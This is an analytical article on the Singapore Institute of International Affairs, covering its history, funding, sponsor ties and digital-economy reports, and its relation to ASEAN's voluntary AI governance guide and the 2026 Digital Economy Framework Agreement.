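# The Singapore Institute of International Affairs and AI governance in ASEAN

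## What the institute is and where it stands among Singapore's AI policy bodies

The Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) is a non-profit think tank in Singapore. It works on the politics, economics and environment of Southeast Asia, and above all on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has eleven member states. The SIIA takes part in artificial intelligence (AI) policy by publishing reports on the region's digital economy and holding forums where ministers meet businesses. Since 2024 it has also organised a yearly summit of Southeast Asian think tanks, which sends recommendations to ASEAN. The SIIA does not write AI rules or do technical AI research.

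For a small trading state, much of AI policy is foreign policy. The leading models come from American and Chinese companies, the data behind digital services crosses borders, and a firm that sells an AI product across Southeast Asia meets different rules in each country. Simon Tay, the SIIA's chairman, made a similar argument in January 2026 at an event with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information. In the SIIA's press release, *Singapore Institute of International Affairs Year Opener 2026* (2026), Tay describes Singapore as a hub and, where possible, a "rule-shaper", which should stay open to all sides and keep the trust of as many as it can. Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* reports Teo's remarks in June that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of AI, from chips and models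 to data and applications. She said they should make sure they can govern the technology and choose their own partners. Such countries have to settle a good deal with their neighbours, and the SIIA has worked on Singapore's relations with its neighbours for six decades.

### Founding, leadership and money

The institute was founded before Singapore became independent. According to the SIIA's *About Us* page, a group of friends interested in international affairs founded it in 1962, but the Union of International Associations, which keeps a yearbook of such bodies, gives 1961 in *Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA)*. The SIIA's registration number, S62SS0073L, may explain the difference. It has the same form as the number in the Economic Society of Singapore's *Audited Financial Statements for the Financial Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026), which belongs to a registered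 society, an association of members on a state register. If the SIIA is also a registered society, as seems likely, the "62" is probably the year it registered, and the founders may have begun meeting the year before.

One of those founders was Tommy Koh, now an ambassador-at-large, who as honorary secretary wrote to Chatham House, the British institute of international affairs, for advice. The president was G.G. Thomson, a Scottish colonial official who ran a centre that taught civil servants about the region's politics and the government's agenda. The institute was therefore close to the state from the start. In 1965, for example, Cambodia, one of the first countries to recognise Singapore's independence, invited a goodwill delegation. The new foreign ministry was not yet well established, so the government asked the SIIA to organise the visit.

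Its later work kept to the region. The chairman's note in the SIIA's *60th Anniversary Dinner Programme* (2022) describes work since 1997 on cross-border smoke haze from forest and peat fires, a 2001 campaign to "Reinvent ASEAN" after the Asian financial crisis, and a 2017 study of global trends with the ASEAN Secretariat, the association's permanent office in Jakarta. The SIIA is also one of the bodies the Singapore government turns to for companies' views, a role relevant to AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the institute gathered business leaders' views for a government taskforce on the economy. Since then, the Competitiveness Commission, a group of multinational companies that the SIIA convenes, has contributed private-sector views to a government economic review, according to the SIIA's *18th ASEAN and Asia Forum* release of 2026.

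An elected, unpaid council governs the institute, and a professional staff runs it. The SIIA's *Our Network* page names 14 council members. Five work or have worked at banks, two are at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, and most of the others come from law, property, accounting and consulting. The page lists no posts at technology companies for any of them. Tay, a lawyer who has taught at the National University of Singapore, is Singapore's non-resident ambassador to Greece, a senior consultant at the law firm WongPartnership and a director of the security company Certis. He also sits on the board of the port authority. He once chaired the National Environment Agency and served as an independent member of parliament.

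The SIIA is not a specialist AI policy body and has no programme dedicated to AI. The footer of its *Annual Fundraising Dinner* (2025) page lists four programmes: ASEAN, Digital Economy, Sustainability and the ASEAN Climate Community. AI falls mostly under Digital Economy, which the page's main menu leaves out. That menu shows only ASEAN, Sustainability and the Emerging Leaders Network, a scheme for future leaders. A website menu is weak evidence of priorities, but the latest items that the SIIA posted on ASEAN in November 2026 also dealt with other subjects, namely Myanmar, green growth and links between Singapore and its Malaysian and Indonesian neighbours.

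The SIIA gets its money from research grants, private donations, corporate sponsorship and membership subscriptions. Donors to its endowment fund can claim tax relief. According to On Think Tanks, a directory of think tanks, the SIIA receives no regular funding from the Singapore government. A government agency did, however, help pay for at least one of its digital reports. The institute posts its yearly accounts on its *Annual Reports* page, most recently for 2024.

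Anyone may apply to join the SIIA, as an individual or as a company. Companies pay for access and for an early understanding of where policy in the region is going. The institute's *Membership* page offers them invitations to 12 closed-door meetings with "global leaders", nine notes a year by the chairman, and regular briefings on geopolitics and sustainability. Each company can extend these benefits to up to five of its people.

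The institute's description of itself as "independent" therefore needs some qualification. No ministry owns the SIIA or pays its running costs. But two former presidents of Singapore are among its honorary members, its chairman holds public posts, and in the anniversary note Tay wrote that the SIIA, "though independent", was committed to assisting the country. Its ties to business are as close. The January 2026 event with Teo took place at the Swiss bank UBS, and one of the speakers was Patricia Quek, who heads wealth management for UBS in Singapore and sits on the institute's council. In the SIIA release, she praises the bank's own AI centre. None of this is improper for a membership body whose purpose is to bring officials and companies together, but it gives the institute little reason to oppose either in public.

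The SIIA also cites its rankings in the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which the University of Pennsylvania used to publish. By the SIIA's account, it has ranked first among independent think tanks in Asia since 2017, has ranked among the top 50 think tanks outside the United States, and came first in 2019 in a region covering South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, excluding India. The 2026 press release puts it first in that region for two consecutive years. In 2020 the index also listed the institute among those with the best response to COVID-19. The 2020 edition was the last; James McGann, the professor who created the index, died in 2021. The claim to have ranked first "since 2017" therefore covers at most four editions, ending in 2020.

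The index was essentially a reputation survey. McGann's team asked think-tank staff, academics, journalists, donors and officials to nominate institutes and then rank them by category. A high ranking shows that people in the field knew the SIIA and thought well of it. It does not show whether a government changed a policy because of the institute's work. The last edition also predates nearly all of ASEAN's work on AI.

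### How ASEAN decides, and what Track Two is

Five governments founded ASEAN on 8 August 1967. Its annual report, ASEAN (2024), lists ten members, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. The members range in wealth from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, to Laos and Myanmar, and in government from democracies to one-party states and a military regime.

ASEAN decides by consensus, so a text goes forward only when no government objects strongly enough to stop it. It has no equivalent of the European Commission, which can propose laws and take a member state to court for ignoring them. The ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta prepares meetings and follows up on decisions, but it cannot compel anyone. Most ASEAN instruments are therefore voluntary, including the 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which recommends practices to companies and governments and leaves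 each country to decide what to do with them. The main exception is trade, where members sign binding agreements.

The ASEAN chair passes to a different member each year, and the chair hosts the summits and has the largest say over the agenda. Singapore takes over in 2027, so the government that the SIIA knows best will have that influence for a year. In June 2026 Teo said that Singapore would put more money into shared digital resources for the region, including language models, governance toolkits and training (*Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, The Star, 2026).

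Under a consensus rule, an idea has to be acceptable to every government before ministers meet. Much of the work of finding out whether it is falls to Track Two, the unofficial counterpart to the government talks that diplomats call Track One. In Track Two, researchers, retired officials and business people try out ideas and pass the promising ones to governments. Serving officials sometimes attend in a private capacity, which lets them hear or suggest proposals without committing their ministries or losing face if the discussion goes badly. But nobody at a Track Two meeting can bind a government, and ministers are free to ignore the results.

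The SIIA has represented Singapore among the region's think tanks since 1984, and in 1988 it helped found their formal network, ASEAN-ISIS. It also has contacts at the top of the ASEAN Secretariat. In August 2025 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, held a session with participants in the institute's Emerging Leaders Network on the sidelines of a forum in Singapore, according to ASEAN (2025).

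### The other Singapore bodies

Many organisations in Singapore deal with AI policy. The most powerful is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under Teo's ministry. It regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry. Since 2019 it has also drafted the country's AI governance frameworks, which are voluntary guidance for companies.

IMDA also leads on AI within ASEAN. It directed the drafting of the 2024 guide, which digital ministers launched in Singapore that February. The guide recommended a standing regional group, and senior digital officials and telecoms regulators set one up in Phnom Penh in March 2024, with IMDA as chair. In January 2025 the ministers widened the group's task to coordinating all of ASEAN's main AI initiatives, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The group drafts regional frameworks and standards,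 runs joint studies and trains officials. It also wrote the guide's 2025 supplement on generative AI.

Anyone who wants to shape ASEAN's AI texts has to reach this group. IMDA names the United States, China and the European Union among its partners, along with Microsoft, Google, UNESCO and the ASEAN Foundation. In June 2025 the group's meeting in Singapore coincided with a Microsoft seminar on AI. In September it met alongside a course for policy leaders, held with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School. The SIIA is not among the partners IMDA names. That list is open-ended, so the institute may still have contact with the group, but it has no visible role there.

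Two other bodies handle testing, and both employ people who can examine how a model behaves. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary with companies as members. The foundation maintains free, open-source software that developers can use to check their systems against governance principles, and tools for testing large language models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which the government designated in 2024, is publicly funded and based in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its researchers work on evaluating AI models and making them safer, and they represent Singapore in the international network of such institutes.

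Among the research institutes, two resemble the SIIA more closely. ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute is a statutory board that parliament created in 1968 to study Southeast Asia, and the state provides most of its money. Its scholars publish papers and commentaries on the region, including some on how individual countries approach AI. It also has a corporate membership scheme, and the 14 members it listed in June 2024 included Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and Temasek, Singapore's state investor.

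The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) is part of Nanyang Technological University. It describes itself in its annual review, RSIS (2026), as both a graduate school and a think tank for strategic studies. Its units include a centre on national security and a cluster for future issues and technology, and its researchers approach AI largely as a security issue.

Grab, the Singapore company behind Southeast Asia's best-known ride-hailing and delivery app, founded the Tech for Good Institute. It is probably the most productive of the think tanks here on AI rules. Its *Tech Governance in SEA* presents the third edition of a study that follows regulation in six Southeast Asian economies, as well as a brief on mid-career workers and AI. Its *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* (2026) summarises a July 2026 event where participants discussed how junior doctors may lose the ability to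 diagnose for themselves if hospitals bring in AI imaging too fast. The Tech for Good Institute's *The Emerging Policy Challenges to ASEAN's Digital Future* introduces a 2022 report by the SIIA as the work of "our partners".

The SIIA is distinctive because it is a membership body without a ministry, a university or a single company behind it, and it also holds Singapore's place in ASEAN-ISIS. This gives it a standing invitation to regional Track Two meetings and a paying audience of companies that want to know what happens there. The ISEAS scheme also admits corporate members to private events, with one invitation per member, but the SIIA builds its whole corporate offer around closed-door meetings.

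The SIIA is weak on the technical side of AI. It names 12 people on its executive team and four fellows, and mentions no AI unit or laboratory. The staff titles in its press releases are in policy, media and stakeholder engagement. Such a team can compare national rules and report what companies find hard about them, but it cannot test a model or independently check a developer's claims about one. It has to rely on outsiders for technical knowledge, and some of the likeliest sources, including Google, Microsoft and Huawei, have also sponsored its reports on the digital economy.

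## Reports on the ASEAN digital economy

The SIIA took up digital policy through its work on trade and regional integration. In 2018, when Singapore last chaired ASEAN, the institute ran a two-day closed-door workshop with Google and the foreign ministry's training programme for foreign officials. According to the SIIA's account, senior trade, finance and information technology officials attended from every ASEAN state. The account lists small businesses, data privacy laws and cross-border electronic payments among the topics discussed, but does not mention AI.

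When the pandemic pushed shops, schools and offices online, the institute began to publish at length on the digital economy. It remained a generalist, and Tay wrote in the foreword to Wau and Kong's *Building a Digital-Green ASEAN* (2023) that the SIIA was "not, as such, specialized in technology or the digital economy".

### How the institute makes a report

Jessica Wau and Janessa Kong, of the SIIA's policy staff, researched the 2023 report between September 2022 and April 2023. They held closed-door roundtables and interviews with officials and companies, and the institute made research trips to Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Tay directed the report. The SIIA launched it that June at Asia Tech x Singapore, a technology conference that IMDA co-organises.

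The institute had prepared its 2022 report, *Charting ASEAN's Digital Future*, in much the same way, through interviews and three closed-door dialogues. *Digital Roundtable 2* (2022) describes the second dialogue, which dealt with data flows between countries and drew senior executives from the public and private sectors.

This method is a good way to find out what officials and companies worry about. Wau and Kong list four reasons why some ASEAN governments resist the free movement of data: privacy, national security, loss of control, and fear of harm to the domestic economy. An official may admit the economic fear more readily in a closed meeting than at a press conference, and anyone drafting a regional agreement needs to know about it.

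Wau and Kong do not report how many people they interviewed, what they asked, or which organisations raised which concern, so readers cannot tell how common each concern was. The appendix names more than 60 participating organisations, including the ASEAN Secretariat, Google, Meta, Alibaba and several Vietnamese research institutes, but no trade union, consumer group or environmental charity. The only ASEAN governments listed are those of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, which Wau and Kong chose partly because they were relatively advanced in digital matters. Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, which would probably find common digital rules hardest to apply, are missing.

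Wau and Kong argue that open data flows bring greater long-term benefits, through foreign investment, than data localisation laws, which make companies keep data on servers inside the country. They may be right, but interviews cannot settle this economic question. They cite no estimate of the benefits of either policy, and they acknowledge that the value of data flows is hard to measure.

### What the reports recommend

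*Charting ASEAN's Digital Future*, published on 1 June 2022, focused mainly on the risk that the region's digital economy would splinter into incompatible systems. According to the Tech for Good Institute's summary, the paper argued that rules on trade and data had gaps, rural infrastructure lagged behind that of the cities, and US-China rivalry was spreading into digital trade. Wau warned in the press release (SIIA, 2022) that a split between rival technology systems would harm ASEAN, which did not want to choose a side.

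The institute called for interoperability, meaning that countries' rules and systems work together without being identical. It also wanted more regulatory certainty for businesses, digital training for small companies, and joint action on the social and environmental harm caused by going digital. Neither the press release nor the Tech for Good Institute's summary mentions AI. The Hinrich Foundation, a trade-policy charity that paid for part of the work, published an outline, *Charting ASEAN's digital future* (2022), six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The outline doesn't mention AI either.

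The European University Institute also published a policy brief by Tay and Wau on digital economy agreements, which are trade agreements in which governments commit to making their digital systems and standards compatible. Singapore made the first with New Zealand and Chile in 2020, and later made others with Australia, Britain and South Korea. According to the SIIA's summary, the brief assesses why countries need such agreements and how competition between the United States and China might obstruct them. The summary does not mention AI either.

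The 2023 report takes up the environmental part of the 2022 argument. Wau and Kong note that digital services use a great deal of energy, much of it in data centres. By their figures, data centres used nearly 1% of the world's electricity, and Singapore had about 60% of the region's capacity. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, which pushed investment towards Malaysia and Indonesia. When it reopened applications, it required a power usage effectiveness below 1.30.

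PUE is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.30, every 100 watts of computing needs another 30 for cooling and other overheads. The ratio does not depend on how much computing a site does or whether its electricity comes from coal or solar power. A data centre can therefore have an excellent PUE and high emissions, which is why Wau and Kong also want a regional grid to carry renewable power across borders.

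They also link data flows to energy use, on the grounds that a company allowed to serve several countries from one site needs fewer sites and so less power. This is plausible, but they give no figure for the saving, and much of the computing would presumably just move elsewhere.

The report ends with ten recommendations. Companies should digitise their supply chains and use the data to track their suppliers' emissions, and data centres should become greener. Governments should allow data to cross borders with safeguards, agree common standards, connect their carbon markets and power grids, train workers, and set up sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Two recommendations bear directly on later ASEAN policy. One is that members should join the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), a scheme that certifies how companies protect personal data. The other is that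 ASEAN should consider a green chapter in its planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA).

The 40-page report has two paragraphs on AI and scattered examples elsewhere. Wau and Kong treat AI almost entirely as a tool for cutting emissions. They cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could lower greenhouse gas emissions by 4% in 2030, and add that trust in the technology "has yet to be completely accepted". They do not discuss what rules AI should follow, who should be liable when it fails, or how to test it. ASEAN published its guide on those subjects eight months later.

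One of the examples also contains an error that a technical reviewer would probably have caught. Wau and Kong write that AI software from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind cut the electricity used in a Google data centre by 40%. According to the title of the DeepMind post they cite, the 40% cut was to the cooling bill alone. At a PUE of 1.10, the level they attribute to leading operators such as Google, everything other than the computing equipment uses about 9% of the electricity, so cutting the electricity used for cooling by 40% would save less than 4% of the total.

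The SIIA's August 2026 report, *Tested Through Turmoil*, is about Singapore's competitiveness and grew out of discussions with the multinational companies in the institute's Competitiveness Commission. The press release, *Singapore's Competitiveness Depends on Deepening Links with ASEAN*, mentions AI three times. Satya Ramamurthy, the report's co-director, says the companies are confident Singapore can handle the opportunities and challenges of AI. One of the 12 recommendations is to work more closely with multinationals on adopting AI. The release also lists AI data centres among the investments that could go to neighbouring areas such as Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia.

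The release contains little on digital trade beyond advice that investors in Singapore should learn more about their neighbours' digital plans. AI was treated as a climate tool in 2023 and as a matter of jobs, investment and competitiveness in 2026, but the release contains no proposal for governing it.

### How the recommendations compare with DEFA

ASEAN members signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is the association's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, as Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, and will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement. It is due to enter into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after the signing. Negotiations ran from 2023 to May 2026, according to Yeo (2026) in *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* They opened in September 2023, three months after the SIIA's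 second digital report, so both SIIA reports came early enough to have influenced the negotiations.

The closest match is on data flows. In 2022 the institute asked for interoperable rules on cross-border data. In 2023 Wau and Kong suggested that DEFA adopt, in part or in full, some of the standards behind the Global CBPR and ASEAN's model contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms for companies sending personal data abroad. The clauses were voluntary, and few companies seemed to use them.

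DEFA sets common rules on data flows but leaves countries room to hold back. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda and other reporters that countries ready to open data flows in a particular sector could do so together and let others join later. Safeguards would cover privacy, business confidentiality and national security. The British industry body techUK, in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, expected the agreement to rule out only "unnecessary" data localisation. Its effect would then depend largely on who decides what is necessary, because governments that want to keep their localisation laws will call them necessary. DEFA therefore moves in the direction the SIIA recommended, though perhaps not as far. ASEAN's summary mentions neither the Global CBPR nor the model clauses.

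There is less to compare on payments. The 2022 report treats the growth of digital payments as a trend. Wau and Kong list payments among the building blocks of a digital economy, but none of their ten recommendations deals with them. DEFA covers electronic payments, and Gan named payment systems as a possible early project. The 2023 report mentions payments as a subject for DEFA only when describing what Indonesia, the ASEAN chair that year, already hoped to include.

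DEFA goes further on AI than the SIIA's reports, whose 2022 and 2023 recommendations contain no proposed AI rules that could have gone into the agreement. In a statement on the end of the negotiations, ASEAN (2026) lists AI among the "emerging technologies" that DEFA covers. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), reviewed the draft a year before the signing and described its AI provisions as cooperation without binding obligations. If the final text kept this approach, DEFA gives governments a forum for working on AI and, like the voluntary ASEAN guide, does not require them to change their domestic rules.

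Even on data flows, a match does not show that the SIIA influenced DEFA. The 2019 e-commerce agreement already covered cross-border transfers of information and the location of computing facilities. In its *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), ASEAN told negotiators to build on that agreement, and the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, traces the list of topics to earlier studies. Wau and Kong were writing about an agreement that officials had already begun to plan, so some of the resemblance probably comes from ASEAN's plans influencing them.

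Other groups wanted similar things. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, submitted suggestions for the draft text. The Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) recommended both the model clauses and the Global CBPR, as the SIIA had two years before. So many organisations asked for freer data flows that readers cannot tell from the final text which of them, if any, the negotiators listened to.

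The SIIA had access to relevant officials through the interviews and roundtables for its 2023 report, which included the ASEAN Secretariat, Singapore's trade ministry and the Indonesian ministry that coordinates economic policy. Ideas could have passed in either direction at those meetings. Showing that the institute had influence would require a negotiator who credits it or a draft that changed after its advice.

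The green chapter is a better test of the SIIA's influence than data flows, because the idea was more distinctive. Wau and Kong wrote that ASEAN and its members had not yet considered digital and green policy together. If DEFA had included such a chapter, the SIIA could fairly have claimed some of the credit. ASEAN's list of what the agreement covers includes digital identity, competition policy and the movement of skilled workers, but nothing on energy or the environment. Other chapters may still contain green provisions, but nothing in the list suggests that the institute's most original proposal for DEFA succeeded.

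### Sponsors and independence

Technology companies helped pay for the reports. Huawei was the top-tier "platinum" sponsor of *Charting ASEAN's Digital Future* (2022), according to the report's download page on the SIIA website, and Amazon Web Services, Google, the Hinrich Foundation and the software company SAP were "gold" sponsors. The key sponsors of the 2023 report were IMDA, Huawei and the data-centre operator Equinix, with Microsoft and Tata Consultancy Services in a lower tier (SIIA, 2023). Equinix and the chemicals company Evonik supported the 2026 report.

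The SIIA's main digital recommendation, freer data flows, would benefit most of these companies, because they sell cloud services, software or data-centre space across borders and save money when they do not have to build in every country. Of the nine organisations that sponsored the 2022 or 2023 report, all but Tata Consultancy Services are also listed among those consulted for the 2023 report. IMDA's role raises a different problem, because the agency helped to pay for advice on a field that it regulates. It also co-organised the event where the SIIA launched that advice.

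The institute guards against sponsor influence mainly through disclosure. The 2023 report names its sponsors on an opening page, lists the organisations consulted, and states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the contributors. The Hinrich Foundation likewise leaves responsibility for the 2022 report's conclusions with its authors. These statements identify possible sources of influence but do not rule it out. The 2023 report does not disclose how much each sponsor paid, whether sponsors saw drafts, or who chose the examples.

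Sponsorship shows most in the examples. Wau and Kong write favourably about Equinix's fuel cells and cooling systems, Huawei's data-centre software and Microsoft's rules for suppliers. In a box on how companies track emissions in their supply chains, two of the three examples are sponsors. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own websites, and the source for Equinix's cooling system in Singapore is an advertorial that Equinix placed with the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. Wau and Kong also praise companies that did not sponsor the report, such as Schneider Electric and Stripe, so a company did not have to be a sponsor to be mentioned. But they say almost nothing about the shortcomings of the sponsors' products.

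The recommendations are easier to defend. Wau and Kong call for stricter environmental rules for data centres, which would cost Equinix money, and they write that governments' worries about data flows should not be dismissed. The OECD, a body of mostly rich-country governments, also supports the central finding. Its *Digital Trade Review of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* concludes that the region's rules on data flows are fragmented and, in some countries, too restrictive, so an institute with no corporate sponsors could have reached the same view.

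Funding from both Huawei and American cloud companies gives Wau and Kong little reason to favour either country's technology, but it does not protect against bias where the sponsors' interests coincide. Wau and Kong record the complaint that small local firms cannot compete fairly with multinationals, but none of their ten recommendations deals with competition policy, which the governments did include in DEFA.

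## Forums and public positions on AI rules and US-China rivalry

Google and Huawei helped pay for the SIIA's digital reports, and executives from both have spoken at its forums. Two of the institute's annual events are relevant to AI. The ASEAN and Asia Forum is a conference where companies hear from ministers and one another about the region's politics and economics. The Year Opener is a shorter dialogue in January about the year ahead.

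### How the forums work

The 13th ASEAN and Asia Forum, on 9 September 2021, was about recovery from the pandemic and the move to digital business. Some 200 executives, industry leaders and policymakers took part, in person or online, according to the SIIA's published highlights, *Seeking Recovery amid COVID-19* (2021). The digital panel consisted of Google's country director for Singapore, an adviser to Grab and Huawei's chief digital officer for the Asia-Pacific, with no one from a regulator, a university or a consumer group. The moderator, Ho Suu Wei, worked on public policy at LinkedIn and was a senior fellow of the institute.

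The panellists discussed the shortage of digital skills, poor rural infrastructure and the rivalry between the United States and China. Michael MacDonald of Huawei wanted open standards and one set of rules for everyone. Huawei had much to gain from these because the United States had restricted its access to American technology since 2019. Ho's panel also had to rate the chances of a digital "golden age", in which the two powers would cooperate on global norms and standards. All three were optimistic about digital growth despite the rivalry. Five years later, the United States and China each lead a separate international grouping on AI.

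Janil Puthucheary, then a senior minister of state, introduced the panel, and his ministry published the full text. In *Speech by SMS Janil Puthucheary at SIIA 13th Asean & Asia Forum* (2021), he says that Singapore is working with ASEAN and others on a "rules-based digital collective" of neutral, interoperable systems. He does not mention AI. The overview in the SIIA's highlights repeats the phrase almost word for word as something the region needs, but the highlights do not quote Puthucheary saying it until a later page. Nine months after the speech, the institute made interoperability a main recommendation of *Charting ASEAN's Digital Future*. The idea was common in trade policy by then, so the institute may not have taken it from the speech, but the government had made its thinking on the subject public before the institute's report came out.

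Josephine Teo discussed AI with an audience at UBS at the Year Opener on 28 January 2026. Admission was free for the institute's members and S$60 for everyone else, according to the SIIA's *Year Opener 2026* (2026). Most public information about the discussion comes from the SIIA's press release, which quotes Teo as saying that the government wanted to signal early that it would pursue AI for the public good, and hoped this would influence companies. She added that public agencies could not be "laggards" and had to master the technology. These remarks are mainly about using AI. The release reports no audience questions or disagreement.

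The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Keynote Dialogue* (2025) records Tay questioning the foreign minister at the previous year's forum, on 5 August 2025. Tay was friendly, and once said he hated to sound like the minister's "echo chamber". He asked some useful questions, including which partners Singapore should look to beyond America and China, and how it could avoid hubris. He also asked about tariffs, Myanmar, Timor-Leste and Singapore's economy, but not about AI. A Bloomberg reporter asked the first question from the floor.

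More than 320 people attended the 18th forum on 3 August 2026. Chan Chun Sing, the defence minister, named energy, finance and data as the "commanding heights of the new economy". Jeffrey Siow, the transport minister, described Singapore's 2027 ASEAN chairmanship as a chance to push regional initiatives forward. The SIIA (2026) lists press coverage and full recordings of both ministers' dialogues, posted by the broadcaster CNA. It lists no recordings of the three panels, so executives' remarks are much harder to check than the ministers'.

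Those panels dealt with competitiveness, investment and ASEAN's partnerships, according to the SIIA's *ASEAN's Competitiveness in an Era of Turmoil and Transformation*, and none was about AI rules. Three of the six donors (Moody's Ratings, Swift and Sembcorp) had an executive on a panel, as did two of the six sponsors in 2021 (Huawei and the bank UOB). Speakers evidently didn't have to come from donors, since the 2026 panels also included academics, an Australian ambassador and a Thai vice-minister. But most speakers at both forums made economic policy or ran large companies, and neither programme included anyone from a trade union or a consumer group.

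### The ASEAN AI guide

ASEAN produced its own AI guidance separately, through meetings of its members' digital ministers and officials. The ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024 (Fong, 2025, *From Paper to Practice*). The guide is mainly for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, which makes predictions or recommendations and does not generate text or images. It does not cover military uses.

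ASEAN sets out seven principles:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when AI is involved in a decision and, as far as possible, why it reached its result.
- **Fairness and equity:** AI should not worsen discrimination.
- **Security and safety:** organisations should assess risks and protect systems from attack.
- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people and not harm them.
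- **Privacy and data governance:** organisations should handle personal data lawfully and look after its quality.
- **Accountability and integrity:** people remain answerable for what a system does.
- **Robustness and reliability:** a system should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

Four components turn the principles into management practice. One is internal governance, which means deciding who is responsible for AI and, in larger organisations, perhaps setting up an ethics board. Another, operations management, covers the data, testing and monitoring of a system throughout its life. A third, communication with stakeholders, includes telling customers about AI and helping employees adapt to it.

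The remaining component, the level of human involvement, is the closest to a rule. An organisation estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then chooses how much control people should keep. For high risks, ASEAN recommends a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which the system only advises and a person decides, as when software suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. In a "human-over-the-loop" approach, a person supervises the system and can step in. In a "human-out-of-the-loop" approach, the system acts alone, which may be acceptable for recommending products in an online shop. ASEAN also warns that people who approve a usually accurate system's outputs all day may stop noticing its mistakes.

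The guide's weakness is that each organisation assesses itself. The definition of harm and the method for calculating its probability and severity depend on the context. A company that wants to save money on human reviewers can therefore decide that its system is low-risk, and the guide does not provide for an outside body to overrule that decision.

One of the guide's examples is UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up whose software predicts hospital bills before patients are admitted. Two data scientists each lead work on a model for the same problem and present the results to an internal team that includes the chief executive. Medical advisers check the outputs before the hospital receives the model for testing. UCARE.AI anonymises the hospital's data, tells patients that AI produced the estimate and gives them a way to raise concerns. The hospital's software can also retrieve from the model the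 factors that mattered most in a prediction.

These are sensible precautions, and they show that a small company can carry out much of what the guide recommends. There is less evidence that they worked. ASEAN reports 82% accuracy at four hospitals but doesn't explain how close an estimate had to be to the final bill to count as accurate. It also says the software reduces bias because machine predictions are "objective", although it warns elsewhere in the guide that biased training data can lead to unfair decisions. UCARE.AI was following Singapore's national framework because the ASEAN guide did not yet exist, so the example cannot show that the regional guide changed what any company did.

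ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI on 17 January 2025, at its digital ministers' meeting. Juwita (2025) reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that adoption remained voluntary. The supplement, which is for policymakers, discusses six risks (ASEAN, 2025): mistakes and users' tendency to treat software as human; disinformation; deepfakes and fraud; infringement of intellectual property; loss of privacy; and bias. Its recommendations cover nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and ways to show where content came from. Its four examples include Thai and Vietnamese language-model projects.

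ASEAN leaves the risks of the most advanced models "for future consideration", on the grounds that such models are not widespread in the region. That is a poor reason to wait, because companies and criminals in Southeast Asia can use a model over the internet no matter where it was trained, and a model can cause harm in a country that has no AI laboratories.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

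Supporters of a voluntary guide usually start from the differences between ASEAN's members. Only six of them had national AI policies in mid-2024, according to ASEAN (2024). A binding regional law would need regulators who can investigate companies and understand the technology, and some governments have few such people. Emerald's *ASEAN AI Guide is a modest but notable step* (2024) judged non-binding guidance a safe strategy for a region with such large gaps in technology.

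Supporters also want to leave room for innovation. Huang and Lee (2025) argue that ASEAN countries should build on the region's open, pro-innovation approach and not copy the European Union, China or the United States. The guide's short history partly supports them. The 2024 text mainly covered traditional AI, though generative AI was already spreading fast, and ministers could add to it within a year. Amending a treaty would probably have taken much longer.

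But a voluntary guide works best on companies that already want to behave well. UCARE.AI had a commercial reason to be open about its estimates, because it needed hospitals and patients to trust them. A company that profits from hiding its use of AI, or from skipping tests, has no such reason and loses nothing by ignoring the guide. In a 2025 brief for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a fellow at RSIS credits the region's innovation-friendly approach with some success but argues that growing risks call for more binding regulation. The fellow suggests working out which countries are ready to enforce rules, with Singapore as a possible benchmark.

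Vietnam's AI law, which came into force in March 2026, is Southeast Asia's first binding legal framework on AI, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*. Singapore has kept to its voluntary framework, which IMDA has revised three times to deal with newer technology such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Indonesia has set out national principles in ministerial circulars, and its financial regulator has issued AI guidelines for banks.

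Vietnam is much poorer than Singapore, so the gap in capacity cannot fully explain which countries legislate. The gap is still a good argument against one law for all eleven members, but a weaker one against national laws in countries that feel ready. After nine months, it is hard to judge whether Vietnam can enforce its law or whether the law will put off investors.

The law also shows a problem with relying on the guide for interoperability. A company that sells the same product in Vietnam and Indonesia now has legal duties in Vietnam but mostly official advice to follow in Indonesia. The guide cannot remove this difference, because ASEAN states that the guide does not replace or override national laws. If more governments pass their own AI laws, companies will face the kind of fragmentation that the SIIA warned about in digital trade.

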